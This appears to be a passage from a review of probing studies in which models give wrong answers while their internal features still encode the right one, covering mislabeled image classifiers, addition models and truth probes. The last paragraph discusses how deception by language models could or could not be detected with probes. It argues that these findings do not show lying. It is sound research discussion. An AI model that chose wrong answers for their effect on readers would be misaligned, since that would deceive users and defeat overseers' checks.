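| Sun, Stolfo and Sachan | Ordinary mistakes | The true first digit | The features contain information about the true sum |
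| Gekhman and colleagues | Ordinary mistakes | The ranking of suggested answers | The features help to pick out the right answer when it is supplied |
| Villuri and colleagues | Ordinary mistakes | Whether a supplied conclusion follows | The features help to judge the conclusion |

The image classifiers are most like the addition models of Du and colleagues. In both cases, researchers trained the network to give specific wrong answers to specific inputs, and the right answer can be worked out from the input. Both also shift from the right answer in earlier layers to the wrong one near the output. The main difference is that the addition models still solved new problems, so training on wrong answers had left the general rule almost intact.

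Gekhman and colleagues' result is less like the case of the mislabeled cat, because the probe reads the features after the model has seen the right answer. It tests recognition, which can succeed even if the model has no representation of "Volvo Buses" before someone suggests it. But their evidence is stronger in another way, because a book's title usually doesn't reveal its author, while even a probe on an untrained network can find some of the class information in a picture. If a probe picks out the right author for books it wasn't fitted on, and the wording of the answers doesn't indicate which one is right, the information must have come from the model's training.

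The threshold explanation doesn't carry over easily to memorized labels. A single shift can help a model that answers YES too often, but random label noise labels some cats "dog" and others "truck". Raising the "cat" score for every picture would correct some of these errors but also misclassify some real dogs as cats. The final features may not even rank the true class second, as in the networks of Li, Fan and colleagues.

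Another problem is that researchers choose the labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a statement can be false even if a model has learned nothing about it. They propose counting a statement as true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it enough, as false if it supports the opposite enough, and as neither otherwise. To test the last category, they made up statements about places, medicines and words that don't exist.

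Across 16 models, common true-or-false probes often confidently labeled such statements true or false. The probes also transferred poorly between topics, and in some settings did worse than asking the model. Such a probe may rely on a feature that happens to match the researchers' labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, which allows for "neither", transferred better. When they shifted a model's features along the direction this probe had found for "true", the probability of the correct words changed more than that of random words, so the model's output depended on that direction.

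It is also not evidence of lying when a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to invalid conclusions because its margins were all on one side of the threshold. It already answered YES nearly every time before it was trained to follow instructions, so the bias didn't come from learning to please users. Du and colleagues' models gave the wrong answers that were in their training set. To show deception, researchers would need evidence that a model chose a wrong answer because of its effect on the reader, and none of these probes measures that.
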